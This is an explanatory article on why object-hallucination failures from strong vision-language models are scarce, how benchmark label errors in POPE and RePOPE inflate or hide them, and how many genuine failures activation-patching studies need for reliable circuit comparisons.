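# Collecting genuine object-hallucination failures from vision-language models that rarely fail

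## Object hallucination and why causal analysis needs failures

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question or instruction, and generates text in reply. One of its best-known faults is object hallucination, in which the output indicates that an object is in the image when it is not. For example, a caption may mention a bench that is not in the photograph, or the model may answer "yes" when asked whether there is a dog in an image without one. Researchers have measured this fault since at least 2018, and some now look for its causes inside the network. They need examples of the fault to do this, but good models produce few.

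### How the model produces an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Further layers mix information between the squares, so the numbers for one square also reflect what surrounds it. The resulting lists are the visual tokens.

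The language model works on tokens too, in its case words or pieces of words. Some designs convert the visual tokens into the same format as the word tokens and put them in one sequence with the question. Others keep the image apart and add layers, known as cross-attention layers, through which the text tokens draw on it. In both designs the language model ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token $t$:

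$$p(t \mid \text{image, text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

When the question calls for a yes or a no, nearly everything depends on two of those scores. The logit margin is the score for "no" minus the score for "yes":

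$$m = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$$

With greedy decoding, the model answers "no" when the margin $m$ is positive and "yes" when it is negative. The ratio of the probability of "no" to that of "yes" is $e^m$, so a margin of 2 makes "no" about 7.4 times as probable as "yes". The margin therefore shows how close a model that answered "no" came to hallucinating, which the printed answer does not.

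This procedure does not guarantee that the picture determines the outcome. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A model trained only on captions, with no access to the image, also ranked "fork" first as the last word. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning systems of the time that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors like "fork", which are more consistent with learned language patterns than with misreading the picture. They inferred this from two stand-in models, so the result describes the errors but does not show where in the captioning model they arise.

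### Captions and yes/no questions

Researchers measure object hallucination in two settings. In the first, the model writes a free caption and a program checks the objects that it mentions. The usual score is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

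For example, a model might write the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for an image with no bench. The program uses a list of synonyms to map "woman" to the category "person", and it finds three objects, one of them hallucinated. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is therefore 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. The list of true objects comes from the object labels and human-written captions for COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 categories of object. The program doesn't count invented objects outside those categories.

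CHAIR remains in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, applies it to captions of up to 512 tokens, written when a model is asked for a detailed description. But the score depends heavily on the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open model, first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The share of hallucinated objects rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent, while the average caption grew by about 40 percent.

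Captions are also harder to use for causal analysis. The hallucinated word appears at a different position in each caption, after different model-written text, and there is no fixed alternative word to compare it with. Asking whether a named object is in the image, as a yes/no question, puts the error at one known position and limits the comparison to two known tokens. This is much of the reason causal work has moved toward yes/no questions.

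The two settings do seem to elicit related behaviour. Li and colleagues found that none of the 1,303 objects InstructBLIP had rejected with a "no" appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. The InstructBLIP result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's captions were very short and left little room to contradict its answers.

### How POPE is built

The standard set of yes/no questions is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), also by Li and colleagues. They randomly selected 500 images with several labelled objects from COCO's validation set and wrote six questions for each, in the form "Is there a ... in the image?". Three questions name objects that annotators labelled, so the expected answer is "yes". The other three are absent-object questions, which name objects missing from the image's labels and have the expected answer "no". This gives 1,500 questions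 of each kind.

POPE has three versions, or splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the splits share the same images and "yes" questions.

One image whose labels include a snowboard, a person and skis shows the difference. Every split contains the three "yes" questions about those objects.

- The random split draws its absent objects by chance from the unlabelled categories. For a snow scene that could well mean a refrigerator or a toaster.
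- The popular split takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole image collection and unlabelled here. For this image they include a dining table and a car. The table has no connection with snow; it qualifies because dining tables are common in COCO.
- The adversarial split takes the unlabelled objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture. Here they are a backpack, a car and a dog.

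The last two rules are based on which objects models tend to hallucinate. When Li and colleagues examined the captions of four models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. Accordingly, the adversarial questions proved the hardest. They also risk having wrong labels, because an object that the model is likely to hallucinate could also be one that is present but that the annotator overlooked. People on skis do wear backpacks, for example, and Neuhaus and Hein found such oversights when they relabelled the images.

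POPE's usual headline number, the F1 score, penalizes a model both for reporting absent objects and for missing present ones. The hallucination rate, the share of absent-object questions that the model answers with "yes", is a more direct measure here. In 2023 that rate was very high for some models. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1 percent of all questions in the adversarial split, half of which called for a "no". Such failures were plentiful but would have taught little about hallucination, because a model that says "yes" to nearly everything has no specific tendency to hallucinate any particular object.

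### Activation patching

To find which parts of a network cause an answer, a researcher has to change those parts and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying one component's internal values (its activations) from one run of the model into another. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to five open models, which can serve as an example here.

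In the clean run, they give the model an image and a question and store its internal values. In the corrupted run, they repeat the question but add random noise to all the visual tokens. The noise has three times the spread of the tokens' normal values, which is enough to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. They then repeat the corrupted run, but restore a single component's value from the clean run and let the model recompute everything downstream. If the answer moves back towards that of the clean run, the component carries some of the visual information that the noise destroyed.

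The measurement uses the score of the correct token minus the score of the incorrect one, written $\Delta$. For an absent-object question the correct token is "no", so $\Delta$ is simply the logit margin. The indirect effect of a component $c$ is the patched difference minus the corrupted one:

$$\text{IE}(c) = \Delta_{\text{patched}}(c) - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

The indirect effect is measured against the total effect, $\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$. Suppose the margin is 3.0 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, and restoring one component raises the corrupted run's margin to 1.1. The indirect effect is then 0.9, about a third of the total effect of 2.8.

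This study calls the two main parts of each layer components: the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the five models, has 36 layers and therefore 72 components, so each question requires 72 patched runs in addition to the clean run and the corrupted run.

### Why the comparison needs both outcomes

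Identifying the components relevant to hallucination requires comparing patching results on failures with those on correct answers. Correct answers alone would show which components carry visual information when the model succeeds. If we patched only on failures, many of the components we found would matter for any question, because the model has to process the words and produce a "yes" or a "no" whether it is right or wrong.

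Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 adversarial POPE samples through each model and sorted them by whether the model correctly answered "no" or hallucinated a "yes". For every component, they compared the indirect effects in the two groups. They kept a component if the difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests and exceeded 0.3 standard deviations. Components with larger effects on correct answers formed what they call the visual grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on hallucinations formed the hallucination pathway. A circuit is a set of components claimed to produce a behaviour together, and the circuits here had between 26 and 48 components.

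On correct answers, the grounding components had a positive average effect in all five models, pushing towards "no". On hallucinations, their average effect was negative, pushing towards the wrong "yes", which could not have been found without collecting failures. Some of this reversal probably follows from how the groups are formed. In a failure the clean run ended in "yes", so restoring part of that run will tend to move the margin towards "yes". The finding is still evidence against the simple explanation that the visual components just stop having an effect when the model hallucinates.

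Intervening is a better test of cause. When Liu and colleagues scaled down the output of the hallucination components, hallucinations fell by up to 76 percent, while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. This step also needs failures, because a researcher cannot show that an intervention removes errors if there are hardly any to remove.

All of this requires open weights, meaning that the developer has published the network's parameters and anyone can run it on their own machines. A commercial model behind an interface returns text and perhaps a few probabilities, so an outside researcher cannot overwrite a value at layer 12. The failures must also come from the model under study. An image that makes one model report a nonexistent dog may not affect another, so errors from a closed system, or from a weak 2023 model, do not help explain a good open one.

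### The shortage and the terms for it

Good open models produce few failures to analyze. On POPE's random split, Neuhaus and Hein counted only 12 "yes" answers from InternVL2.5-78B to the 1,500 questions about objects labeled absent, and a wrong label can make a correct "yes" look like an error.

An apparent failure is a "yes" to a question about an object that is labeled absent, when nobody has checked the label. It becomes a genuine failure once a person has looked at the image and confirmed that the object is absent. If careful annotators cannot settle the answer, the image and question form an ambiguous item, which counts as neither a failure nor a correct answer. Neuhaus and Hein give the example of asking whether there is a bear in an image of a teddy bear.

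Genuine failures also differ in how they arise. An ordinary failure occurs on an image that nobody selected for its difficulty, with a plain question and the model's usual decoding. A researcher obtains a mined failure by searching for images or questions that the model gets wrong, or by sampling its answers at a raised temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

Researchers can respond to the shortage of failures in four ways. They can correct the labels and keep the failures that remain, search for images and questions on which the model fails, sample repeatedly at a higher temperature until it fails, or study contrasts that do not require it to fail. Searching and sampling yield more failures, but an explanation based on those failures applies to everyday use only if ordinary failures occur on the same kinds of images and have the same internal causes.

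## How many failures are left and how many an analysis needs

The number of failures depends heavily on which absent objects the questions name. Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 open models on POPE and published the counts for each split. PaliGemma2-3B answered "yes" to 10 of the 1,500 absent-object questions in the random split and to 64 in the adversarial split. The much larger InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 12 and 112, respectively. These are apparent failures, counted against COCO's original labels.

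| Model | False "yes", random | False "yes", popular | False "yes", adversarial | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 10 | 46 | 64 | 305 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 68 | 112 | 254 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 20 | 67 | 103 | 275 |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 74 | 132 | 210 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 | 229 | 361 | 98 |

Every count is out of 1,500. The last column covers the questions about present objects, which all three splits share.

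A model may hallucinate rarely partly because it answers "no" when uncertain, even if it recognizes objects no better than other models. PaliGemma2-3B rarely reports an absent object, but it also misses about a fifth of the objects that COCO's annotators marked as present. InternVL2.5-26B misses far fewer but wrongly answers "yes" far more often. It had the highest average F1 score of the 17 models under the original labels, so a model can score well on POPE's main measure and still produce hundreds of apparent failures on the adversarial split.

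Very small failure counts also depend on how the evaluation extracts a yes or no from the model's output, so a difference between 10 and 12 failures means little. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of doing this, including searching the generated text for either word, but could not verify which one any published baseline in its survey had used.

### Why accuracy stays near 90 percent

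InternVL2.5-78B answered 91.1 percent of the random split correctly. Of its 266 errors, 254 were missed objects and only 12 were hallucinated objects (false "yes" answers). Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error, so it can stay near 90 percent even when the model almost never hallucinates an object on the test.

Many of the misses are also correct answers to mislabelled questions. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the "yes" questions and found that the object was absent in 9.3 percent of them and that another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example. Someone who answered every clear question in the random split correctly would score about 88 percent against the original labels if none of their answers to the ambiguous questions matched, and about 95 percent if all of them did (calculated from the relabelling shares). InternVL2.5-78B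 scores within that range. Its accuracy rose to 96.3 percent when Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous questions.

### How close the models of 2026 are to the ceiling

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) lists POPE accuracies of 88.84 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89.11 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. For the reasons above, these averages are almost no help in estimating how many hallucinations remain.

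*To See or To Please* (2026) reports accuracy, F1 and the share of "yes" answers for 200 questions per split. If half the questions in each split concern absent objects, these figures imply that Qwen3-VL-32B gave false "yes" answers to 0 of 100 absent-object questions in the random split, 7 in the popular split and 20 in the adversarial split. Molmo2-4B gave 15, 28 and 40. These counts reproduce the published F1 scores. With samples this small, 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 percent, and 20 out of 100 with roughly 13 to 29 percent.

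*To See or To Please* concludes that POPE is saturated because seven of its nine models exceed 85 percent accuracy and the top six are within three F1 points of each other. That is a good reason not to use POPE for ranking models, but a model that wrongly answers "yes" to a fifth of the adversarial questions still provides many failures to study.

Results with corrected labels are harder to find for current models. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, used the RePOPE labels for COCO images but tested two models from 2023. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that 98.0 percent of the answers its system gives after a single view of the image are correct on RePOPE. That figure leaves out the system's other answers and counts missed objects as well as hallucinations as errors.

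Models fail much more often on other tests. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) introduced DASH-B, which includes 1,341 images without the named object, chosen because two other models had hallucinated on them. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" on 40.9 percent of these, compared with 97.3 percent on POPE, which makes about 790 failures on DASH-B. LLaVA-OneVision scored 60.1 percent, and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, scored 76.7 percent. These models were available by early 2025, so current ones may do better.

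Even a recent model hallucinates often when it writes captions. *CLOSE* (2026) found at least one hallucination in 60.1 percent of the captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. On COCO images, CHAIR counted 440 hallucinated objects in the same model's captions, 127 of them wrongly. *ReactBench* (2026) used different tests on the newer Qwen3.5 family and found that Qwen3.5-27B's hallucination rate ranged from 1.1 to 57.0 percent across one group of twelve questions, depending on what the question asked.

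"Near-ceiling" is therefore a fair description of the better open models' results on the random split. It is doubtful for the popular split and wrong for the adversarial split, at least until someone checks the labels.

### The failures in the dual-pathway study

This explains why causal studies tend to use the adversarial split. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) drew 1,500 samples from it for three models, and Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 for each of five models in the patching study described earlier. They report hallucination rates from 12.6 percent for InternVL3-8B to 15.9 percent for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. At Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of 13.1 percent, 1,000 samples would give 131 failures and 869 correct answers.

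To compare the two groups they used Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the groups vary equally. The measure behind their minimum of 0.3 standard deviations is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{hallucinating}}}{s}$$

The two $\bar{x}$ terms are the average effects in each group, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. Grounding components therefore have a positive $d$ and hallucination components have a negative one. The corrected p-value also had to be below 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B had 14 grounding and 12 hallucination components, while LLaVA-v1.6-7B had 18 and 30. Grounding components clustered in the middle and late layers, while hallucination components clustered in the early layers and at the two ends of the network.

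Between 61 and 83 percent of the grounding components' individual effects were positive on correct answers, depending on the model, compared with only 21 to 33 percent on hallucinations (the "polarity flip"). The hallucination pathway had no consistent reversal. Liu and colleagues also restored all the components of a pathway at once. For correct answers and hallucinations alike, the joint effect was on average about a third of the sum of the separate effects, so the components largely duplicate one another. They infer that the duplicate copies remain during a hallucination but carry the wrong content, though the earlier caveat about how the groups are formed applies to this inference.

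### What the percentages count

Liu and colleagues describe the 1,000 questions as if all of them named absent objects, but the reported rates don't fit this description well. LLaVA-v1.6-7B has a hallucination rate of 13.4 percent in the setup description but only 5.0 percent in the later test of suppression, a gap too large to be chance. Its total error rate in the later test, including missed objects, was 11.5 percent. For all five models, the setup rate is within two percentage points of the later total error rate, and closer to it than to the later rate of false "yes" answers.

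One possible explanation is that the 1,000 questions included some about present objects, and the "hallucinating" group included misses ("no" answers about those objects). If half the questions named absent objects, a 5.0 percent rate would give LLaVA about 25 false "yes" answers, and most of its 134 "hallucinations" would be something else (arithmetic). The published description contradicts this reading, but checking the study's code should settle the question. Until then, the number of hallucinations behind each circuit is uncertain.

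The suppression test used a separate set of 500 questions. Liu and colleagues used 100 to choose how strongly to scale down the hallucination components and reported results on the other 400. Their tables show that 50 of the 100 selection questions named absent objects. If half of the 400 test questions did too, the drop in LLaVA's rate from 5.0 to 3.0 percent is a drop from 10 failures to 6.

The rates for InternVL3-14B also give whole numbers out of 200. Those for the other three models do so only out of 250, and their accuracies fit 500 questions rather than 400. This suggests that their results cover the whole set of 500, including the 100 questions used to choose the setting, in which case they are not fully held out. The percentages translate into the following counts, all of which are arithmetic:

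| Model | Absent-object questions | False "yes", before → after | Reported reduction | Present objects missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 250 | 21 → 10 | 52% | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 200 | 10 → 6 | 40% | 36 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 250 | 46 → 11 | 76% | 30 → 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 250 | 39 → 14 | 64% | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 200 | 31 → 18 | 42% | 17 → 31 |

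LLaVA's result is too small to show that suppression reduces failures. McNemar's test, the usual way to compare answers to the same questions before and after a change, uses only the questions whose outcome changed. Its p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would split those questions at least as unevenly between corrections and new failures. If suppression corrected four failures and created none, the exact two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. If it also created some failures, the p-value is higher. Even if every change is a correction, at least six are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

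The search for LLaVA's best setting relied on similarly few failures. Suppressing all 30 hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so Liu and colleagues tried only the strongest few. On the test set, suppressing 3 or 5 components raised the failures from 10 to 13, suppressing 8 or 10 lowered them to 6, and suppressing 15 lowered them to 8 (arithmetic). It's hard to see a pattern in differences of two or three questions.

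The other four reductions are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 11 one-way changes would give a p-value of about 0.001. But in every model, suppression added at least as many missed objects as it removed hallucinations, as the last column of the table shows. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B lost 35 false "yes" answers and gained 36 misses, so its accuracy barely changed. Adding a constant to the logit margin on every question, so that the model says "no" more readily, could produce much the same result.

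Liu and colleagues argue against such a general bias. When they switched off the grounding pathway, accuracy fell to chance, and the models failed in different ways. Four answered "no" to everything or nearly everything, while InternVL3-8B seemed to guess. They also scaled randomly chosen components in three models, and hallucinations rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points. This random control shows that the choice of components matters. The selected components push answers towards "yes", but the counts don't show that they do so specifically when the object is absent.

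### How many failures a comparison needs

A comparison of two groups is limited by the smaller one. For modest effects, the standard error of Cohen's d, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is roughly

$$\text{SE}(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of failures and $n_2$ the number of correct answers. With 131 failures and 869 correct answers this is 0.094, so an effect of 0.3 is 3.2 standard errors from zero.

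How many standard errors are enough depends on the correction for multiple tests. Qwen3-VL-8B has 72 components, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that Liu and colleagues used compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. If 26 components pass, the cutoff for the last of them is about 0.018, or 2.4 standard errors. The chances of detecting a true effect of 0.3 at that cutoff are as follows (all arithmetic):

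| Failures in 1,000 questions | Standard error of d | Effect of 0.3, in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 0.094 | 3.2 | about 80% |
| 71 | 0.123 | 2.4 | about 50% |
| 12 | 0.290 | 1.0 | about 9% |

The middle row is a realistic outcome of checking the labels. When Augustin and colleagues checked 137 apparent failures by the first PaliGemma model on POPE, they confirmed that the object was absent in 71, about half. If 500 of the 1,000 questions in the dual-pathway study named absent objects, Qwen3-VL-8B's later rate of 8.4 percent would imply 42 failures on those questions. With 42 failures, an effect of 0.3 would be only 1.9 standard errors.

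With 12 failures, a component would need an observed effect of about 0.7 to reach the same cutoff. The strongest component in Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination pathway had an effect of that size, and the next two had 0.63 and 0.61, so an analysis with 12 failures would probably miss most of the pathway. The effects that did pass would tend to be overestimates, because chance would have helped them reach the cutoff. Adding correct answers would not solve this, because the standard error with 12 failures cannot fall below 0.289, however many correct answers there are.

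The same formula limits what can be concluded from a robustness check in the study. Liu and colleagues moved the threshold for d from 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.35 and found that each pathway kept at least five components in every model. But that 0.05 shift is about half a standard error at 131 failures, and they reused the same data. A new sample of questions could change which components are in the circuits more than this check did. POPE also asks three absent-object questions about each image, and failures on the same image are unlikely to be independent, which makes the real standard errors somewhat larger.

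At the random-split rate of 12 failures per 1,500 questions, collecting 131 failures takes about 16,400 absent-object questions, eleven times as many as that split contains. Finding enough images with trustworthy labels is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since finding the failures takes only one ordinary run per question and the compute-heavy patching can wait until they are known. If half the apparent failures turned out to be wrong or ambiguous, as in the PaliGemma check, the requirement would rise to roughly 31,600 questions.

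A suppression test would also have too few failures. At this rate, a test set of 200 absent-object questions would contain one or two, so even an intervention that removed them all could not produce the six one-way changes needed for significance.

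## Correcting the labels and keeping the genuine errors

The simplest way to address the shortage is to collect the errors a model already makes on an ordinary benchmark and discard those that are really label errors. POPE's images are largely unselected, its questions are plain, and the model can answer with its usual decoding, so the failures that remain after the labels are checked are about as close to ordinary failures as a benchmark can supply. The adversarial split is somewhat less ordinary because it favours objects that models tend to hallucinate. But a researcher who searches for difficult images or raises the temperature changes much more, and then has to show that the change did not also alter the cause of the failures.

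### How RePOPE relabelled the questions

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 images and agree on whether to label each question "yes" (the object is visible), "no" (it isn't) or "ambiguous" (it's unclear). RePOPE reverses the labels they found wrong and leaves out the ambiguous questions.

| Original label | Split | Object present | Object absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
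| "Yes" | shared by all three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| "No" | popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| "No" | adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| "No" | average | 1.7% | 94.0% | 4.3% |

Wrong "yes" labels mostly come from lookalikes and related objects. COCO's annotators labelled parsley on a plate as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" labels mostly involve objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous questions tend to be about what counts as part of a category, such as whether an airport vehicle is a car.

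Among the 1,500 questions labeled "no" in the random split, 5 have overlooked objects and 19 are ambiguous (arithmetic). InternVL2.5-78B had only 12 apparent failures there, so these 24 items could account for all of them. The adversarial split has 33 overlooked objects and 109 ambiguous items.

Before RePOPE, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) had corrected some of POPE's labels and removed ambiguous questions in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, calling the result POPE-R. They don't say how many labels they changed. In their results, the share of "yes" answers is the same to two decimals before and after the revision, which is unlikely if they really removed questions. RePOPE is better documented, although Neuhaus and Hein don't report how often their two labellers initially disagreed.

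It also covers only part of POPE. Chen and colleagues used 27,000 POPE questions but had no corrected labels for the two thirds that come from two other image collections.

### How many apparent failures are genuine

Only 1.7 percent of the "no" labels are wrong, but these errors matter a lot because a good model rarely answers "yes" to a question about an absent object. When it answers "yes" to a question labeled "no", a wrong label is one of the likelier explanations.

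Augustin and colleagues showed this with PaliGemma, which answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 absent-object questions in the three splits. They relabelled all 137. In 35 cases (25.5 percent) the object was there, so the model was right. Another 31 (22.6 percent) were ambiguous, which leaves 71 genuine failures. Even these may include repeats, because the popular and adversarial splits can ask about the same object in the same image, as with the car in the snow scene described earlier.

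A short formula gives the share to expect for other models. Let $a$, $m$ and $u$ be the shares of absent-object questions where the object is truly absent, where it is present but mislabelled, and where the case is ambiguous. Let $r$ be the model's hallucination rate on truly absent objects and $q$ the share of ambiguous items to which it answers "yes". If the model also answers "yes" whenever an overlooked object is present, then

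$$\text{genuine share} = \frac{r\,a}{r\,a + m + q\,u}$$

The denominator is the apparent hallucination rate, which is what a researcher sees before checking any labels. With the adversarial split's values ($a = 0.905$, $m = 0.022$, $u = 0.073$) and $q$ set at one half, the results are as follows:

| True hallucination rate | Apparent rate | Genuine share of apparent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.9% | 61% |
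| 3% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 13% |

Under these assumptions, a model that never hallucinated would still have an apparent hallucination rate of about 5.9 percent. Label errors therefore account for a larger share of the apparent failures in better models.

### Failures that correction uncovers

Correcting the labels also adds failures. Suppose an image shows a scooter, the label says it contains a motorcycle, and the model answers "yes" when asked about a motorcycle. POPE counts that answer as correct. RePOPE changes the label to "no", so the question becomes an absent-object question and the answer becomes a failure. RePOPE reverses 139 labels this way, for the same questions in all three splits (arithmetic).

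This is why the random split has more failures after correction than before. InternVL2.5-78B goes from 12 to 33 and Ovis2-8B from 22 to 45. In the adversarial split, correction removes more failures than it adds.

| Model | Random, before → after | Adversarial, before → after | "Yes" to the 139 reversed questions | Genuine among the original adversarial failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 10 → 29 | 64 → 57 | 19–29 | 28–38 |
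| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 33 | 112 → 85 | 21–33 | 52–64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 20 → 42 | 103 → 92 | 22–42 | 50–70 |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 → 45 | 132 → 114 | 23–45 | 69–91 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 → 111 | 361 → 317 | 51–111 | 206–266 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. For InternVL2.5-78B, at most 12 of the 33 random-split failures can predate the correction, so 21 to 33 come from the reversed questions. The adversarial split contains the same reversed questions, so subtracting those failures from its total of 85 leaves 52 to 64 of the original 112 failures.

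InternVL2.5-78B therefore hallucinates on 15 to 24 percent of the reversed questions, compared with less than 1 percent of the random split's original absent-object questions. Lookalikes are evidently much harder than randomly chosen objects. Calling a scooter a motorcycle could also have a different internal mechanism from reporting a backpack on a skier who has none, so a causal analysis should at least mark the reversed questions and check whether its results on them match its results on the rest.

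POPE-R shows a similar pattern. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on the random split rose from 85.8 to 91.2 percent, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 92.1 to 89.6 percent.

InternVL2.5-78B's true hallucination rate on the adversarial questions was around 4 percent, for which the formula predicts that about 40 percent of apparent failures are genuine. The counts show a genuine share of 46 to 57 percent, so the formula somewhat underestimated it here. The model answered "yes" to only about a third of the ambiguous items (30 to 42 of 109), and it missed some of the overlooked objects itself, answering "yes" for 18 to 23 of the 33.

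Results from causal studies that use the original labels need a similar but rough discount. If Liu and colleagues used those labels, roughly 6 to 12 of the 21 false "yes" answers calculated earlier for Qwen3-VL-8B would be genuine hallucinations. The lower figure uses the formula unchanged, and the higher one uses values closer to InternVL2.5-78B's. Neither accounts for chance variation, which matters a lot with only 21 cases.

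Wrong labels can mislead such a study as well as weaken its results. When a model detects a person behind glass and answers "yes", the components that carry the visual information are working properly. If the label wrongly says there is no person, the study would count that answer as a hallucination and could identify those components as part of the cause. Nearly all the damage is in the smaller group, the answers counted as hallucinations, which is the group the study is about. The group of correct answers is barely affected, since only 10 to 15 of InternVL2.5-78B's 1,388 "no" answers in the adversarial split concerned objects that were really there.

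### A rule for ambiguous items

The safest rule is to leave ambiguous items out of both groups and decide which items are ambiguous before looking at the model's answers. In the teddy bear example, a model that answers "yes" may have recognized the toy and used the word "bear" broadly.

The rule removes 30 to 42 of InternVL2.5-78B's "yes" answers in the adversarial split, while 52 to 64 count as genuine errors. Some of the discarded cases may have the same internal cause as the genuine ones. A sensible precaution is to run the analysis again with the ambiguous "yes" answers included as failures. If a component is in the circuit in only one of the two versions, that result depends on how people define the object.

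Annotators also need written definitions for cases that are unclear in other ways. Lin and colleagues describe an image of a girl playing a video game on a console that needs a television, with no television in view. They treat answering "yes" when asked about a television as creativity and put such cases in a separate test. But the question is about what is in the image, so under the definition used here the answer is a hallucination. In another of their examples, the model reports an orange because the picture contains an orange frisbee. The failure is genuine because the fruit is absent, but it comes from misreading the question, so researchers studying visual processing might want to exclude it.

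More annotators would make the boundary less dependent on two people's judgement. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated 5,000 COCO images with more annotators. Annotators first marked every possible instance of a class, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The share of votes for each class forms a "soft label", for example 0.6 for "bowl".

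Penquitt and colleagues compared these labels with expert ratings. On COCO, the average soft label for the proposed class was 0.74 when the experts thought the class was clearly correct, 0.42 when they were unsure and 0.17 when they thought it was wrong. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.2 to 0.3, so a cutoff would still misclassify many items, but it would make the rule explicit and repeatable.

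The same study found that people tend to confirm whatever class an annotation task proposes. Compared with showing annotators no proposal, proposing a class raised its vote share by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 4.5 points for animals. A statistical correction reduced these differences to 7.2 and 3.5 points. This matters for checking hallucinations because the question "Is there a bowl in the image?" proposes a bowl. It would be better to ask the checker what the object is before mentioning the model's answer.

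### Rechecking only the disagreements

Checking only the apparent failures, as in the PaliGemma audit, shows which of them are genuine, and for InternVL2.5-78B it means reviewing 192 answers instead of 6,000. But it can only remove failures from the set, because a "yes" that matches a wrong "yes" label is counted as correct and never reviewed.

For PaliGemma, the audit left 71 failures, while RePOPE's counts add up to 159 across the three splits, with the reversed questions counted three times. If both sets of labels agree on the audited items, PaliGemma also failed on about 29 reversed questions that the audit could not have found ((159 − 71) / 3 ≈ 29).

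Finding hallucinations that a new dataset's labels wrongly mark as correct takes a lot of checking. InternVL2.5-78B gave 1,246 "yes" answers that matched POPE's labels, and only 21 to 33 of them were hallucinations, so a checker would have to look at roughly 40 to 60 answers to find one.

Selective checking also makes models look better than they are. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of items that nearly all the tested models answered against their label. Removing the items that the auditor flagged lowered every model's error, as expected when the audit covers only items that nearly every model got "wrong". The study also estimates that 0.8 percent of the unaudited items in most of its test sets have wrong labels, but 5.4 percent in POPE. The rate calculated from RePOPE's figures is similar, at about 5.5 percent of all POPE questions, counting both "yes" and "no" labels.

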